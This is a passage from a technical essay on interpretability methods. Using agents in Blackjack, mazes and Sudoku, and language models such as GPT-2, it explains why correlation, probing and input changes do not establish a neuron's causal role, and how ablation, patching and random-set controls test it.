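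Norton explains this by saying that neuron 54 encodes value, while the other two mainly support the choice of action. Neuron 54 may correlate with value, but that can't explain the lower score. The training algorithm uses the value estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but during play the policy head alone chooses the actions. Removing neuron 54 may well spoil the value estimate, but a wrong estimate can't affect how the paddle moves. The removal must have changed the actions through the second trainable layer and the policy head, causing the loss of 12 points. The correlations also don't distinguish neuron 54 from neuron 42, which correlates with value almost exactly as strongly.

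A more likely explanation is that neuron 54 influences the action in combination with the other two neurons. A straight-line fit to any one of the three accounts for at most 27 per cent of the variation in the value estimate, but a small network that receives all three accounts for 99.3 per cent. Actions could also depend on the combination. For instance, if one neuron tracked the ball's height and another the paddle's, the right move would depend on the difference between the two heights. An agent that follows the ball closely would sometimes move up and sometimes move down at every paddle height, so the paddle neuron alone would be a poor predictor of the direction.

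One could check this by training a small network to predict the action from neurons 42 and 47, then testing whether adding neuron 54 improves the predictions. Another possibility is that zeroing neuron 54 gives the second layer combinations of inputs that never occur in normal play. We also can't tell which of the three neurons matters most without scores for removing neurons 42 and 47 one at a time.

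Norton's agents for the game Freeway show the opposite error. Pressing "up" on every frame earns about 65 per cent of the best possible reward, and some agents learned to do only that. One had four active neurons in the first trainable layer, and removing all four lowered its score only from 22.0 to 21.9. Another had five active neurons and scored 20.8, but removing them lowered its score to 0. In the first agent, the neurons were active while it pressed "up", but the biases were enough to produce the action.

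### Probes for an agent's goals

Probes can detect patterns across neurons that no single neuron reveals, but they are just as open to confounding. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a test on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer (the type of network used in language models) with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. The researcher trained linear probes to predict which achievement the agent would complete next, which item it would gather or make next, and which square it would interact with next.

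The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation without access to the agent's network. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. An agent standing next to coal with the right pickaxe will probably mine it, and a probe can learn this whether or not the network represents "get coal" as a goal.

The researcher then tried to steer the agent towards new goals by adding a probe's vector, the direction used to detect a goal, to the agent's activations. The agent didn't pursue the new goals, and the researcher concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. This conclusion is reasonable but goes slightly further than the evidence, because the agent could represent a goal in a form that both linear probes and this kind of steering miss.

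The researcher could redirect the agent by changing its weights, but not by using the directions that the probes had found. They trained copies of the agent on single rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most back into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well as the copies.

Probe directions did influence behaviour in another game, Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to extract the planned movements of the agent and the boxes from the activations. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations steered the agent in specially designed levels, although for one type of network the researchers had to multiply the vectors by four. At later layers, they redirected the agent's route more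 successfully than the boxes, even though the probes were more accurate there than at earlier layers. A probe's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to where an intervention will work.

Whether a network uses information can also depend on the situation. Grant and colleagues found that linear probes could easily extract the written instruction from their robot policies. When they left the instruction blank for one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate fell only from 99.2 to 96.0 per cent in a set of tasks where the scene made the task clear, but from 98.8 to 12.0 per cent in a set where the same scene allowed several tasks. A probe that can extract the instruction in both sets doesn't show that the policy relies on it much more in the second.

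### Correlation rankings and ablation rankings

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) made an early comparison of correlation and ablation in agents. They trained agents on three control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart, and correlated each neuron's activation with the agent's output over an episode. They then silenced blocks of neighbouring neurons. In the cart task, silencing neurons 100 to 119 of the first layer made the agent fail, and the activity of the remaining neurons then correlated more strongly with its actions. Across all ablations in this task, low returns tended to go with strong and varied correlations. In a task with a pendulum but no cart, the pattern was reversed.

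Meyes and colleagues take a high correlation to mean that a neuron contributes to moving in a particular direction. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they chose the blocks by position, not by correlation. A failing agent also visits different states, which alone can change the correlations.

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) directly compared rankings in language models. They gave five models a record containing a website's name and IP address and asked for one of the two. They first used ablation to find the attention heads that matter for the answer, between one and nine per model. Each head outputs a list of numbers, which they call neurons.

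They ranked the neurons in these heads in two ways. Information gain, with eight bins, measured how well a neuron's activation distinguished questions about a record from arithmetic questions. Ablation measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell when the researchers set the neuron to zero. They also built a detector for questions about network records from the top neuron in the ablation ranking. The table gives its AUC, the probability that it scores a random relevant prompt above a random irrelevant one:

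| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | different head | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The two rankings agreed on the top neuron in one model out of five. Their agreement on the head in Qwen3-8B is uninformative because there was only one candidate head. In that model, the neuron with the largest effect on the answer was a poor detector, with an AUC of 0.665, compared with an average of 0.633 for random neurons from the same head.

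The two rankings may disagree partly for reasons other than a difference between association and effect. One measures association with the type of question, while the other measures effect on the probability of the answer. Telling a record from an arithmetic question is also easy, so many neurons may score close to the maximum, and which one comes first may matter little. Comparing the whole rankings would be more informative than comparing the top neurons.

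The last column shows how much an association depends on the data. For the new test, Kadir and colleagues used network records from another source and trivia questions. Three of the five detectors now did worse than guessing, although the models had not changed. Similarly, the activity of a neuron in an agent may go with moving left in one set of levels and moving right in another, even though the neuron's output weights stay the same.

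### Skill neurons

Correlation can still be useful for choosing neurons in practice. In *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to stop agents from forgetting old tasks while learning new ones. They looked for "skill neurons", whose activity correlates with success at a task.

Their method checks two things at every step: whether the neuron is more active than its average, and whether the agent is doing better than its average. Acc is the share of steps on which the answers match, and the neuron's score is

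Score = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

A neuron that is reliably quiet during success therefore scores as high as one that is reliably active. The lowest possible score is 0.5. The researchers selected the highest-scoring 20 per cent of neurons and slowed those neurons' learning on the next task by multiplying changes to their incoming weights by 0.2 × (1 − Score). For a score of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.02. The other neurons learned at the normal rate, and the agent occasionally practised on stored experience from earlier tasks.

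They compared this with protecting randomly selected neurons, on pairs of simulated robot tasks that the agent learned in turn:

| Pair of tasks | Success, random neurons | Success, skill neurons | Forgetting, random neurons | Forgetting, skill neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open window, close window | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Open drawer, close drawer | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Press button, open window | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

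On the last pair, practising on stored experience without protecting any neurons gave a success rate of 0.70, so protecting random neurons hardly helped. Correlation with success was clearly a useful way to choose which neurons to protect, although each result is an average over only three training runs.

This is weaker than showing that each selected neuron causes success. A neuron that detects an open drawer would score highly on the drawer-opening task because success activates it. Protecting a few such neurons does little harm when the aim is to preserve a skill, but it would be a mistake to say that one of them made the agent open the drawer. Lan and colleagues also scored neurons against success, not particular actions, so a skill neuron need not favour any one action over another.

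## Changing the agent's situation to test a neuron

A recording of an agent at play can't separate a neuron's influence on the agent's action from that of the situation that activates the neuron. Jiang and colleagues also tested their Blackjack agent and an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft by changing the situation so that a chosen neuron was no longer active, then checking whether the agent took a different action.

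### Matching neurons to descriptions

Their method starts from simple statements about the state, such as "the player's total is 18" or "the left leg touches the ground". Joining up to five of these with "and", "or" and "not" gives a longer description. For each neuron, a search looks for the description that is true in the states where the neuron is active and false elsewhere. The measure of fit is the Jaccard similarity:

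J = (states where the neuron is active and the description is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

There are too many combinations to try each one, so the search keeps the ten best at each length and builds on those. Neuron 28 matches "a total of 17 to 21" with a J of 0.92. The best description of neuron 60 has a J of only 0.60, so the neuron and its description disagree in 40 per cent of the states included in J.

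Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, developed this search for image classifiers and for networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They too altered inputs to change the network's answer and judged a neuron's contribution by its output weights. But they warned that such explanations can't by themselves "establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions".

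Jiang and colleagues studied the second hidden layer, which must be the last one because its listed weights connect directly to the action scores. They chose neurons to test by "weight analysis", looking for neurons with strong connections to an action. They don't say whether "strong" means a large weight or a large contrast.

### Two rankings of the same five neurons

The choice between weight and contrast changes the order of the Blackjack neurons:

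| Neuron | Active mainly when | Weight to Stick | Weight to Hit | Contrast (Stick − Hit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | total is 6 to 10 | −0.811 | −0.352 | −0.459 |
| 28 | total is 17 to 21 | 0.371 | 0.157 | 0.214 |
| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | −0.195 | −0.083 | −0.112 |
| 60 | total is 20 or 21, dealer shows 10 | −0.148 | −0.268 | 0.120 |
| 6 | total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.078 | −0.189 | 0.267 |

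The neurons rank 13, 28, 17, 60, 6 by the size of their weight to Stick, and 13, 6, 28, 60, 17 by the size of the contrast. Neuron 6 moves from last to second because it raises the score for sticking and lowers the score for hitting. Neuron 17 drops from third to last because it lowers both scores by similar amounts.

A search for positive weights to Hit would select only neuron 28, whose activity favours sticking.

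### The tests

The spacecraft agent plays LunarLander, in which it can fire a main engine, fire one of two side engines, or do nothing. Jiang and colleagues picked neuron 5 for its strong connection to "fire left engine". In the original state, the lander was to the right of the landing pad's centre, at horizontal position 0.27. The neuron's value before the ReLU was 4.00, and the agent fired the left engine. The researchers then changed the position to −0.24 and left everything else unchanged. The neuron's value fell to −4.48, so the ReLU set its activation to zero, and the agent fired the main engine.

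They ran three similar tests in Blackjack, all on hands without a usable ace:

| Neuron | Original hand | Value before ReLU | Action | Changed hand | Value before ReLU | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 against 9 | 2.044 | Stick | 14 against 9 | −1.030 | Hit |
| 13 | 6 against 9 | 2.042 | Hit | 17 against 9 | −6.891 | Stick |
| 17 | 15 against 9 | 1.069 | Hit | 15 against 5 | −0.921 | Stick |

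In all four tests, the neuron stopped activating and the action changed in the direction its description suggests. Jiang and colleagues drew two conclusions about what causes the agent's choices: that the descriptions "genuinely capture the network's decision-making logic", and that knowing which neurons connect to which actions makes it possible to control the agent.

### Why the tests don't settle the cause

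The experimenters changed the hand but never set a neuron's activation directly. Changing a hand's total from 20 to 14 alters the input to every neuron in the first layer, and through them the activity of many neurons in the second. So the tests show that the hand affects both neuron 28 and the action, but they do not show whether any of the effect on the action occurs through neuron 28.

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, distinguishes experiments that change the input and measure the neuron from experiments that change the neuron and measure the output. Jiang and colleagues ran only the first kind. A neuron that is active on high totals but has equal weights to both actions would also have passed their test.

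Their results also show that the agent can stick when neuron 28 contributes little. It sticks on 15 against the dealer's 5, a hand on which neuron 28 should be inactive if its description is right.

Mu and Andreas found a similar case in an image classifier. One neuron was active on water that isn't blue and had a large weight to the label "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the classifier's answer changed to "grotto". But the same edit produced the same change in several other networks, which don't contain this neuron, so we can't tell from the edit alone which neurons were responsible in any of the networks.

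*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) uses the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter, such as moving a game character to a new position. The paper studies saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect an agent's output, and identifies 46 claims about agents based on these maps in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

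They also recommend changing the game in ways that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers mirrored the bricks, the map didn't highlight the tunnel in its new position.

Neuron 5 can be checked in a similar way. According to its description, the neuron is silent when the lander is between −0.25 and 0 and active again further to the left, if speed and angle stay the same. Moving the lander to −0.30 should therefore reactivate it. If the neuron stayed silent, "right of centre" would be a better description than the one the search found. This would test the description, but still not the neuron's effect on the action.

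It also helps to know how often an irrelevant change alters the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that inserting even a neutral sentence into a model's written reasoning before it acted changed its preferred action in 9.6 per cent of cases. There is no such baseline for the Blackjack and LunarLander agents, because there are only four examples, all chosen to break a neuron's description.

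### Separating the neuron from the hand

Two further experiments would measure how much of the effect the neuron mediates. Let x be the original state, x′ the changed state, and h_j(x) the neuron's activation in x.

- Patching keeps the state and changes the neuron. The agent sees x, but the neuron takes the activation it has in x′. The margin becomes m(x | do(h_j = h_j(x′))).
- Holding changes the state and keeps the neuron as it was. The agent sees x′, but the neuron stays at its activation from x. The margin becomes m(x′ | do(h_j = h_j(x))).

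If patching makes the agent switch to the new action, the change in this one neuron is sufficient for the switch. If holding stops the agent from switching, the change in the neuron is necessary for it. A neuron can pass one test and fail the other. If it fails both, the rest of the network can account for the switch, and the neuron changes the margin only slightly, if at all.

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may affect patients' health directly, but also give them headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which affects their health too. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* treats the neuron like the aspirin. The input's direct effect is the change in output that remains when the neuron is held fixed, and its indirect effect is the change produced by patching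 the neuron. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) instead measures the indirect effect as the part of the total change that disappears when the neuron is held fixed.

For a last-layer neuron in a plain network, both versions of the test give the same number, the neuron's contrast times the change in its activation. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the two results can differ widely. In the four-neuron agent, for example, neuron E feeds neurons B and C. Suppose a new state raises E from 2 to 4 and also raises B's other inputs from −10 to −5. Patching E's new value into the old state adds 4.8 to Left's lead. Holding E at 2 in the new state reduces that lead by 12.8, because B is now active at both values of E and responds to the whole difference. A researcher who ran only one version could badly misjudge E's importance.

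Mueller and colleagues advise comparing inputs that differ as little as possible, so that patching identifies only the neurons that respond to that difference. The LunarLander pair fits this advice well because its two inputs differ in only one number.

### What the tests would probably find in Blackjack

The published numbers are enough to calculate the indirect effects. Neuron 28 adds 0.214 × 2.044, or about 0.44, to the lead of sticking over hitting on the hand of 20, and nothing on the hand of 14. Neuron 13 adds 0.94 to the lead of hitting over sticking on a total of 6, and neuron 17 adds 0.12 to that lead on a total of 15 against a dealer's 9. Jiang and colleagues don't give the total leads, so we can't tell from these figures whether any of the neurons determined the choice.

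The rules of the game allow a rough estimate, however. The game deals from an infinite deck and pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the dealer draws until reaching at least 17. The exact value of each action, assuming perfect play afterwards, follows from this. With 20 against a 9, sticking is worth about 0.76 and hitting about −0.85, a margin of 1.61. If the agent's scores matched the true values, the two tests would give these results:

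| Neuron | Change of hand | Stick's lead, original hand | Same hand, neuron patched | Stick's lead, changed hand | Same hand, neuron held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | total from 20 to 14 | 1.61 | 1.17 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| 13 | total from 6 to 17 | −0.25 | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.81 |
| 17 | dealer's card from 9 to 5 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

A negative lead means the agent hits. Patching neuron 28 would leave the agent sticking on 20 by a wide margin, so the neuron wouldn't be why it sticks there. But holding the neuron active on 14 would make the agent stick when it should hit. For neuron 13, both tests would change the action. For neuron 17, patching would narrowly switch the agent from hitting to sticking on 15 against a 9, but the agent would still switch to sticking against a 5 with the neuron held.

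So neuron 17, which ranks last by contrast, might determine the agent's action on a close hand, while neuron 28 might make no difference on the hand that Jiang and colleagues chose for it. But a trained agent's scores are never exactly right, and an error of 0.05 in the margin would be enough to reverse the result of patching neuron 17. Anyone with the trained network could replace these estimates with real results by rerunning each hand with one activation changed.

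In a plain network, every effect of the hand passes through the last hidden layer, so the indirect effects of the Blackjack agent's 64 neurons must add up to the whole change in the margin. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses the same property in a different kind of network, where no path bypasses the intermediate variables. With the true values, changing the agent's hand from 20 to 14 shifts the margin by 1.72, and neuron 28 accounts for about a quarter of the shift. Changing the hand from 6 to 17 shifts the margin by only 0.38. Neuron 13 alone would shift it by 0.94, so the other neurons together would have to shift it by 0.56 in the opposite direction.

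### Patching in a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the patching test on a game-playing agent. The agent had been trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of neurons that respond to the same feature in different parts of the picture. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels whose activity marks the position of the cheese.

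They tested these channels in 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent saw one maze, but the 11 channels' activity was replaced with that from another maze. The agent's most likely action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The Blackjack tests lack a baseline like the 11 per cent. The two figures show that the channels also carry some information about other features of the maze, but that the position of the cheese matters more.

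The researchers also compared editing the channels with moving the cheese. They measured the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step on the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel to mark the square and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square gave a higher value than either edit, so some of the cheese's influence on the action must bypass these channels. Moving the cheese while holding the 11 channels at their old activity would measure that remaining influence more directly.

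### Language models

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* used patching to study gender stereotypes in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". After "The man said that", "he" was 13.1 times as probable as "she". The researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave neurons the activations they have when the word is "man". In GPT-2 Small, patching about 4 per cent of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them.

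In GPT-2 Small, the effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, while patching all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. The paper concludes that the neurons amplify one another. But part of the gap comes from measuring effects as a ratio of probabilities, because effects that add up in the margin between two scores multiply in that ratio. Margins would be a better basis for comparing single neurons with groups.

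Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether a good description of a neuron predicts its causal role. GPT-4 had written descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, such as "years between 2000 and 2003". The researchers sampled 300 of the highest-rated descriptions. When text fitted its description, a neuron was active 64 per cent of the time, and only half of its activity occurred on such text.

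Huang and colleagues then patched neurons between prompts such as "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is" to see whether the model's answer would follow the patched year. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the relevant words did much better, and in the first layer the top 20 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. That 20 per cent is still hundreds of neurons, and they found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as the neuron's description predicted.

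## Switching neurons off or replacing their activity

An intervention, unlike a new hand, changes only the neurons the researcher chose, so any change in the action scores must come through them. The result also depends on the value that replaces the normal activation.

### Choosing the replacement value

The researcher runs the agent twice on the same state. In the second run, the code overwrites the chosen neuron's activation before the next layer uses it.

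In the four-neuron agent, neuron C has an activation of 5 and the agent goes left by a margin of 0.5. Suppose that over many states, C's activation is 5 three quarters of the time and 1 the rest of the time, so its average is 4. The usual interventions then give these results:

| Intervention on C | New activation | Left's lead | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 | Left |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.5 | Right |
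| Mean ablation | 4 | 0.1 | Left |
| Resample ablation | 5 or 1 | 0.5 or −1.1 | Right in a quarter of draws |
| Patching from a state where C is 1 | 1 | −1.1 | Right |
| Stimulation | 8 | 1.7 | Left |

Zero ablation tests whether the agent would make the same choice if the neuron were silent. Without C, it wouldn't.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's average over many states. It tests whether the choice depends on the neuron being at its present level rather than its usual one. C is only slightly above its average, so the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the agent still goes left. C therefore counts as necessary for the choice if we switch it off, but not if we set it to its average. The result also depends on which states are averaged. If C is nearly always 5 when the agent goes left, replacing it with its average over only those states would change almost nothing.

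Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation in another state, picked at random, and repeats this many times. It tests whether the choice depends on the information the neuron's activity carries about the current state. The agent goes right in a quarter of the draws. The average lead over all draws is 0.1, the same as with mean ablation, because the output layer only multiplies and adds. But mean ablation doesn't show these changes of action, because it sets C to 4, a value C never takes in play.

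When resampling several neurons, the researcher can copy all their activations from one other state or draw each from a different state. If two neurons cancel each other in every state, copying both values from the same state preserves the cancellation, but separate draws break it and make the pair look influential.

In activation patching, unlike in resampling, the researcher chooses the other state for a reason, for example because it is similar but the agent goes right in it.

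Stimulation sets the neuron to a high value to test whether it can produce an action. Raising C only strengthens the choice the agent was already making, but raising D from 3 to 6 gives Right a lead of 1.0. Stimulation can also reveal the influence of a silent neuron, which zero ablation can't. If Right leads by 1.0 in a state where B is silent, zeroing B does nothing, but setting it to 1 puts Left ahead by 1.0. This is evidence that B can change the agent's choice, but B may never be active in such a state during normal play.

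Researchers don't always choose between these methods based on the question they are asking. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tried zero and mean ablation on language models that score the quality of a reply. The effects of mean ablation varied much more from model to model, so they used zero ablation throughout. Steadier results are easier to compare, but that doesn't make zero activity the right baseline. If the two methods give different results, as they do for C, it is better to report both.

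### Measuring the outcome

The change in the score margin is the most sensitive measure, because it includes effects too small to change any action. The share of choices that flip is easier to interpret, but it depends on how close the choices were to begin with.

For a policy network, the researcher can compare the action probabilities before and after:

change = ½ Σ_a |p_a − p′_a|

Here p_a is the probability of action a before the intervention and p′_a is the probability after it. With a softmax, the four-neuron agent goes left with a probability of 0.62. Zeroing C lowers this to 0.18, a change of 0.44. Replacing C with its average lowers it to 0.52, a change of 0.10. Comparing probabilities avoids counting moves that differ only because the agent picked at random.

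Total reward per game is the most common measure and the hardest to interpret, because a single changed action alters every state that follows. If an ablation changes 2 per cent of choices, independently at each step, 64 per cent of games will include at least one changed action after 50 steps, and 98 per cent will after 200. The score therefore reflects both the neuron's effect on each choice and how well the altered agent copes with unfamiliar situations.

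The drop in reward after an intervention doesn't measure how many actions changed, because a single changed action can cause a large drop. In Sokoban, one wrong push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the level impossible to solve.

A large effect may also not show up in reward. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, removed the whole last convolutional layer of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The agent still solved the 20 test mazes, but it took more steps on average. Recording only whether it reached the cheese would have missed this effect.

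To avoid these problems, a researcher can record the states that the intact agent visits, then give each one to the altered network and count how many choices change. The altered network's choices are never carried out, so its mistakes can't accumulate. The researcher can then run complete games on the same levels, with and without the intervention, to see how much the changed choices matter.

### Testing a selected set of neurons

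Suppose a researcher has used a rule, such as "the five neurons with the largest weight contrast", to select neurons that supposedly drive an action. Switching them off changes some choices. But switching off any five neurons might do that, so the researcher needs a comparison. A full test goes like this:

1. Fix the selection rule, the number of neurons, the type of ablation and the outcome measure before looking at any test results.
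2. Apply the rule using one set of games, and keep other games for the test. Splitting by game matters because neighbouring frames of the same game are almost identical.
3. Ablate the selected neurons on the held-out states and count the changed choices.
4. Draw many random sets with the same number of neurons from the same layer, matching each selected neuron with one of similar average activation and spread.
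5. Ablate each random set on the same states and count again.

The p-value is again (b + 1) / (N + 1), where N is now the number of random sets and b is the number of those sets that change at least as many choices as the selected set. Say the selected neurons change 140 of 1,000 choices, and 30 of 999 random sets change at least 140. Then p = 31/1000, or 0.031. If the rule were no better than random selection, its neurons would rank this high about 3 per cent of the time.

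The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. If switching off the random sets changes 95 choices on average, switching off the set picked by the rule changes only 45 more per thousand. The p-value is also valid only if the researcher tried just one rule. If this rule was the best of five, a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.155.

Tanwar and Atanasova found that zeroing the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest average activation did more damage than zeroing random neurons. But zeroing changes a highly active neuron more than a quiet one, so the comparison favoured the selected neurons. When neurons are selected by output weight, comparing them with neurons of similar activity makes the test more specific, because it separates the effect of selecting by weight from the effect of activity.

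The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that zeroed a group of "value neurons" in a language model and recorded the activity of a neuron in a later layer. The peaks and troughs of its activity moved. Zeroing an equal number of random neurons in the same layers left its activity largely unchanged. This is a useful check, but with only one random set, the formula can't give a p-value below 0.5.

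Comparing the selected neurons with random sets shows whether they matter more than other neurons, but not whether they matter for one behaviour in particular. Neurons that every action depends on would also matter more than random ones. To rule this out, the researcher has to ablate the same neurons and measure a different behaviour. When Tanwar and Atanasova zeroed the selected neurons in models trained to prefer harmless replies, accuracy fell by 12 points on tests of harmlessness and rose slightly on tests of helpfulness, whereas general damage to the model would have lowered both.

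The experiments below use some of these controls, but none uses all of them. None used the size of output weights to select neurons, so they test other ways of finding neurons that cause an action.

### The maze agent

In 2023, Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels that track the cheese in one layer of the maze agent, which has 32,768 activations. They found the first, channel 55, by comparing the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened the agent's tendency to go to the cheese and had no other visible effect.

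The best-known result came from stimulating channel 55. The researchers set one of its activations to a large positive value, at a position corresponding to a spot in the maze, and the agent headed for that spot. This worked reliably for targets in the upper right part of the maze and less well elsewhere. Changing one activation out of tens of thousands was often enough to redirect the agent.

The researchers also resampled the 11 channels from other mazes, and did the same with 11 other channels from the same layer as a control. The table gives the average change in the agent's action probabilities over 30 mazes:

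| Channels | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese made a difference of 0.38 percentage points for the selected channels and practically none for the others. But the selected channels had a larger effect even when the cheese was in the same place. They may carry other information about the maze, or they may be more influential than the average channel. Someone who compared only 1.26% with 0.54% would have attributed the whole difference to the cheese. Mini and colleagues thought the results were weaker than they should be if these channels carried only the position of the cheese.

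The percentages are averages over every square in the maze, including corridors with only one sensible way to go. The researchers point out that many tiny changes could produce the same average as large shifts at a few important squares.

The researchers also recorded how the cheese changed the layer's activity when the agent was at the starting square, and subtracted that change at every step. The agent then mostly ignored the cheese. When they added random numbers of similar size instead, its movements became incoherent, so disturbing the layer wasn't enough by itself to make the agent ignore the cheese.

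In an agent trained later on mazes with three keys and a gem, the same channels responded to all four targets, at different levels of activity. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could make the agent go for the green key first instead of the blue one. The agent's activations controlled which key it went for, even though it had no "green key neuron".

### Steering robots and cars

In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues selected neurons by a form of correlation and then stimulated them. Their agents control simulated cars and robots. Each output is continuous, such as the steering angle, so there are no separate choices to switch between.

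They recorded every neuron over five episodes, along with measurements of movement such as speed and rate of turning. They cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 steps and calculated the strength of each frequency in each window. For each measurement, they chose the neuron with the most similar pattern of frequencies. For example, they would choose a neuron as the turning neuron if its activity rose and fell at the same rhythm as the car's turning.

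The similarity in rhythm doesn't indicate which way to push the neuron, so they also calculated the average phase difference p between the two signals, and from it

ρ = 1 − |2p| / π

The correlation ρ is 1 when the signals rise and fall together and −1 when one rises as the other falls. The researchers then replaced the neuron's activation with ρ times a strength. They found the strength by trial and error or let an automatic controller set it.

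The driving agents had trained on roads with light traffic and were tested on 20 new roads with heavier traffic, traffic cones and broken-down cars. One agent reached its destination on 75 per cent of runs by itself. When a person could press keys that stimulated the selected neurons, this rose to 95 per cent, and the average number of collisions and similar incidents fell from 3.37 to 0.05 per run. The person intervened on fewer than three steps per run. A four-legged robot that couldn't sense obstacles walked 6.6 metres through a simulated forest by itself and 16.9 metres with this kind of help. A robot trained to see the obstacles walked 18.6 metres.

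These gains reflect both the influence of the neurons and the judgement of the person pressing the keys, so a test without a person is more informative about the neurons. In a robot trained to follow turning commands, Li and colleagues fixed the command at zero and let an automatic controller adjust the activation of the turning neuron. The robot followed a target direction about as precisely as it did with normal commands.

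The selected neurons can therefore steer the agents. The comparisons don't include randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much matching frequencies helped. In a small network, many neurons might turn the car if their activity were changed enough. The researchers also didn't test whether the agent turns normally without its turning neuron, so the results are evidence that these neurons are sufficient for turning, but not that they are necessary.

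### Sudoku

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a network with a language model's architecture to solve Sudoku puzzles one placement at a time. The network scores each of 729 placements, one for every combination of 81 cells and nine digits. It learned by imitating written solutions rather than from rewards, but its placements are much like an agent's actions.

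They looked for neurons in the last layer that respond when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. For each cell and neuron, they took the neuron's average activation when the cell had one possible digit and subtracted its highest average for any other number of possible digits. Most of these differences were close to zero. A cut-off of 3.0 left 91 neurons, one each for 71 cells and two each for the other ten.

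The output weights of these neurons are unusually easy to interpret. A typical neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its own cell almost equally, by about 3.00, and changes the scores for other empty cells by only −0.02. It can therefore influence which cell the network fills in next, but not which digit goes there.

To test this by ablation, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 held-out boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. They took the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill and replaced their activity with its average. The score of that placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the other placement rose by 0.66. Both scores come from the same run on the same board, so general damage to the network can't explain the difference.

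The drop of 11.4 is much larger than the 3.00 calculated from the weights, probably because 3.00 is the effect of one unit of activation. If so, the ablation lowered the activation by nearly four units, which is consistent with the cut-off of 3.0 used in the selection.

The network chooses the digit before the last layer of neurons. By then, the correct digit had the highest score of the nine in 98.8 per cent of cases. To find out what determines this choice, the researchers trained linear probes to detect whether a digit is already present in a given row, column or box. On 300 boards, they then replaced the values along the relevant probe directions with those from the next board, where the network had just placed the digit. The network now acted as if the digit were already there, and its preferred placement changed in 95 to nearly 100 per cent of cases, depending on the layer.

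So explaining a placement by its last-layer neuron would give the right cause for the choice between cells but the wrong cause for the choice of digit.

### OthelloGPT

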